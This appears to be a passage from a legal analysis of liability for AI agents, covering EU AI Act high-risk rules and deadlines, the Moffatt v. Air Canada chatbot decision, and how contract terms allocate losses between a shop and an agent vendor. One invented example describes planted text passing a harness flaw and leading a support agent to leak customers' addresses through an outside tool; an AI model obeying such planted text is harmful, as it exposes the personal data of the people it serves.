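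Under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms. If an office agent's terms prohibit its use in hiring but its instructions explain how to rank CVs, the prohibition wouldn't keep the agent out of the high-risk class. It is less clear whether the prohibition would release the provider from having to help a customer who used the agent to rank CVs.

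The Omnibus also postponed the duties for high-risk systems. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), less than a week before those duties were due to start. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products. Until December 2027, the delivery company can run its agent without the override that the Act will require, though data protection and discrimination law already apply. According to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator, the Omnibus did not defer the transparency duties of providers whose systems interact directly with people, which would matter if the agent chatted with applicants.

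### Where the roles fit agents badly

Gardhouse and colleagues criticise how little the Act requires of deployers, who choose an agent's tools and permissions. A provider must build oversight measures into a high-risk system or specify them for the deployer, but the Act doesn't clearly oblige the deployer to implement them. Suppose a vendor's hiring agent asks a recruiter to confirm each rejection, and the customer turns this step off. If the vendor's instructions require confirmation, the customer seems to have broken its duty to follow them. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this general duty covers complex oversight mechanisms, so a vendor that wants customers to keep a control on should say so explicitly in the instructions.

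Companies that supply an agent's tools fall outside the Act's main roles. In the ticket case, these would include GitHub and the operator of the ticket server. The Act relies mainly on contracts between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, and the EU's AI Office may draft voluntary model terms for these contracts. Gardhouse and colleagues consider this the most difficult gap. It is serious, but giving every tool supplier a provider's duties would be a hard way to close it, because a supplier like GitHub can't assess the risks of each agent that connects to it. A narrower duty to keep logs and share them after an incident would be more realistic.

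The Act's oversight rules also assume that someone can stop a system in a safe state. If a recruiter stops the hiring agent after it has sent 300 rejections, the candidates have already read them. A provider has to report a serious incident once it can establish a causal link to its system, but when a model, an outside tool and a customer's settings together cause the harm, each company may have too little evidence to establish that link.

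Many companies won't know which rules apply to them. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which experts couldn't conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. An agent that trains a company's own staff, for example, may or may not count as vocational training.

A rejected candidate also can't sue under the Act itself, but can complain to a national authority or bring a claim under other EU law, such as data protection law. Enforcement therefore depends on the national authorities and the AI Office. The office reportedly had 125 staff in late 2025, and several of its six units don't work on enforcement.

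### What the Air Canada tribunal decided

People harmed by a company's software can often sue under older law. The Air Canada case is the usual example, although it concerned a chatbot that gave information rather than an agent that took actions.

According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt booked flights after his grandmother died in November 2022, relying on a statement by Air Canada's chatbot that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The chatbot's answer linked to a page saying the airline didn't accept requests after travel, and Air Canada refused Moffatt a refund. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

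The tribunal treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show five things:

1. Air Canada owed them a duty of care.
2. The chatbot's statement was untrue or misleading.
3. Air Canada made the statement negligently.
4. Moffatt reasonably relied on it.
5. This caused them a loss.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything on it. The tribunal also found that customers didn't have to check one part of the website against another, and ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

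The decision supports the view that a company must answer to its own customers, but it is narrower than people often suggest. Air Canada lost because it hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal didn't hold that a company is liable for every mistake its software makes, so a company that had tested its chatbot properly might have a defence against a similar claim. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms but never submitted them, so the tribunal didn't decide whether suitable terms could have protected it.

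The tribunal also didn't consider who had built the chatbot. No vendor took part in the case, and Air Canada didn't say what kind of software it used. If a supplier's mistake had caused the wrong answer, Air Canada would have needed a separate claim against that supplier. The tribunal is a small-claims body with informal procedures, not a court as CoSAI describes it, and courts don't have to follow its decisions.

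### How a contract can remove a supplier's duty

A company's claim against its supplier depends largely on their contract. For example, CoSAI's rule that harness makers share accountability for highly autonomous agents wouldn't override AgenFleet's disclaimer for incidents caused by outside tools.

Suppose an online shop pays $30,000 a year for a support agent. A flaw in the harness lets planted text through, the agent leaks customers' addresses through an outside tool, and the shop loses $400,000. The vendor is clearly at fault. In this invented case, the amount the shop could recover depends on the contract:

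| Terms of the contract | The shop recovers |
|---|---|
| The vendor is fully liable for losses it causes | $400,000 |
| The vendor's liability is limited to one year's fees | $30,000 |
| The limit rises to $300,000 for security failures | $300,000 |
| The vendor excludes all incidents involving outside tools | $0 |

An indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses, can make the shop's position worse. If the shop has promised to cover any claims arising from its use of the agent, and its customers sue the vendor, the shop may have to pay the vendor's costs as well. The shop should check whether the promise excludes claims caused by the vendor's mistakes, and whether its own liability has a limit too.

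Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, argues that users who accept a tool's terms take on the risk of using it, except for serious bugs. He uses Promise Theory to trace responsibility among independent parties. He starts from the premise that nobody can make a promise on someone else's behalf, so a supplier can only offer a service, and the recipient decides whether to accept and use it. On this view, the company that builds an agent is responsible for acting on the model's answer, because it could have rejected that answer, and the agent's owner has the ultimate responsibility.

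This is a theory of responsibility, not a statement of current law. It is weak where it assumes that the recipient can refuse in practice. The shop could have chosen another vendor, but it couldn't block the leak as it happened because it had no way to detect the flaw in the harness. Burgess allows that negligence could shift blame back, which would probably apply to a vendor that knew about the flaw and didn't fix it. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that software providers in the United States have sometimes shifted risk management onto users, and that this can undermine safety when users lack practical control.

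The shop's customers never signed its contract with the vendor, so the vendor's exclusions don't reduce what the shop owes them. A vendor also can't use its terms to cancel its duties under the AI Act, although the terms may still determine which company pays for a failure. If an agent is outside the high-risk class, the harness maker may have no such duty, and the shop has to negotiate for the protection it needs. The most useful changes would be a higher liability limit for security failures, access to the vendor's logs and a deadline for reporting incidents. If the vendor refuses all three, the shop can still limit its losses by giving the agent access to fewer addresses.
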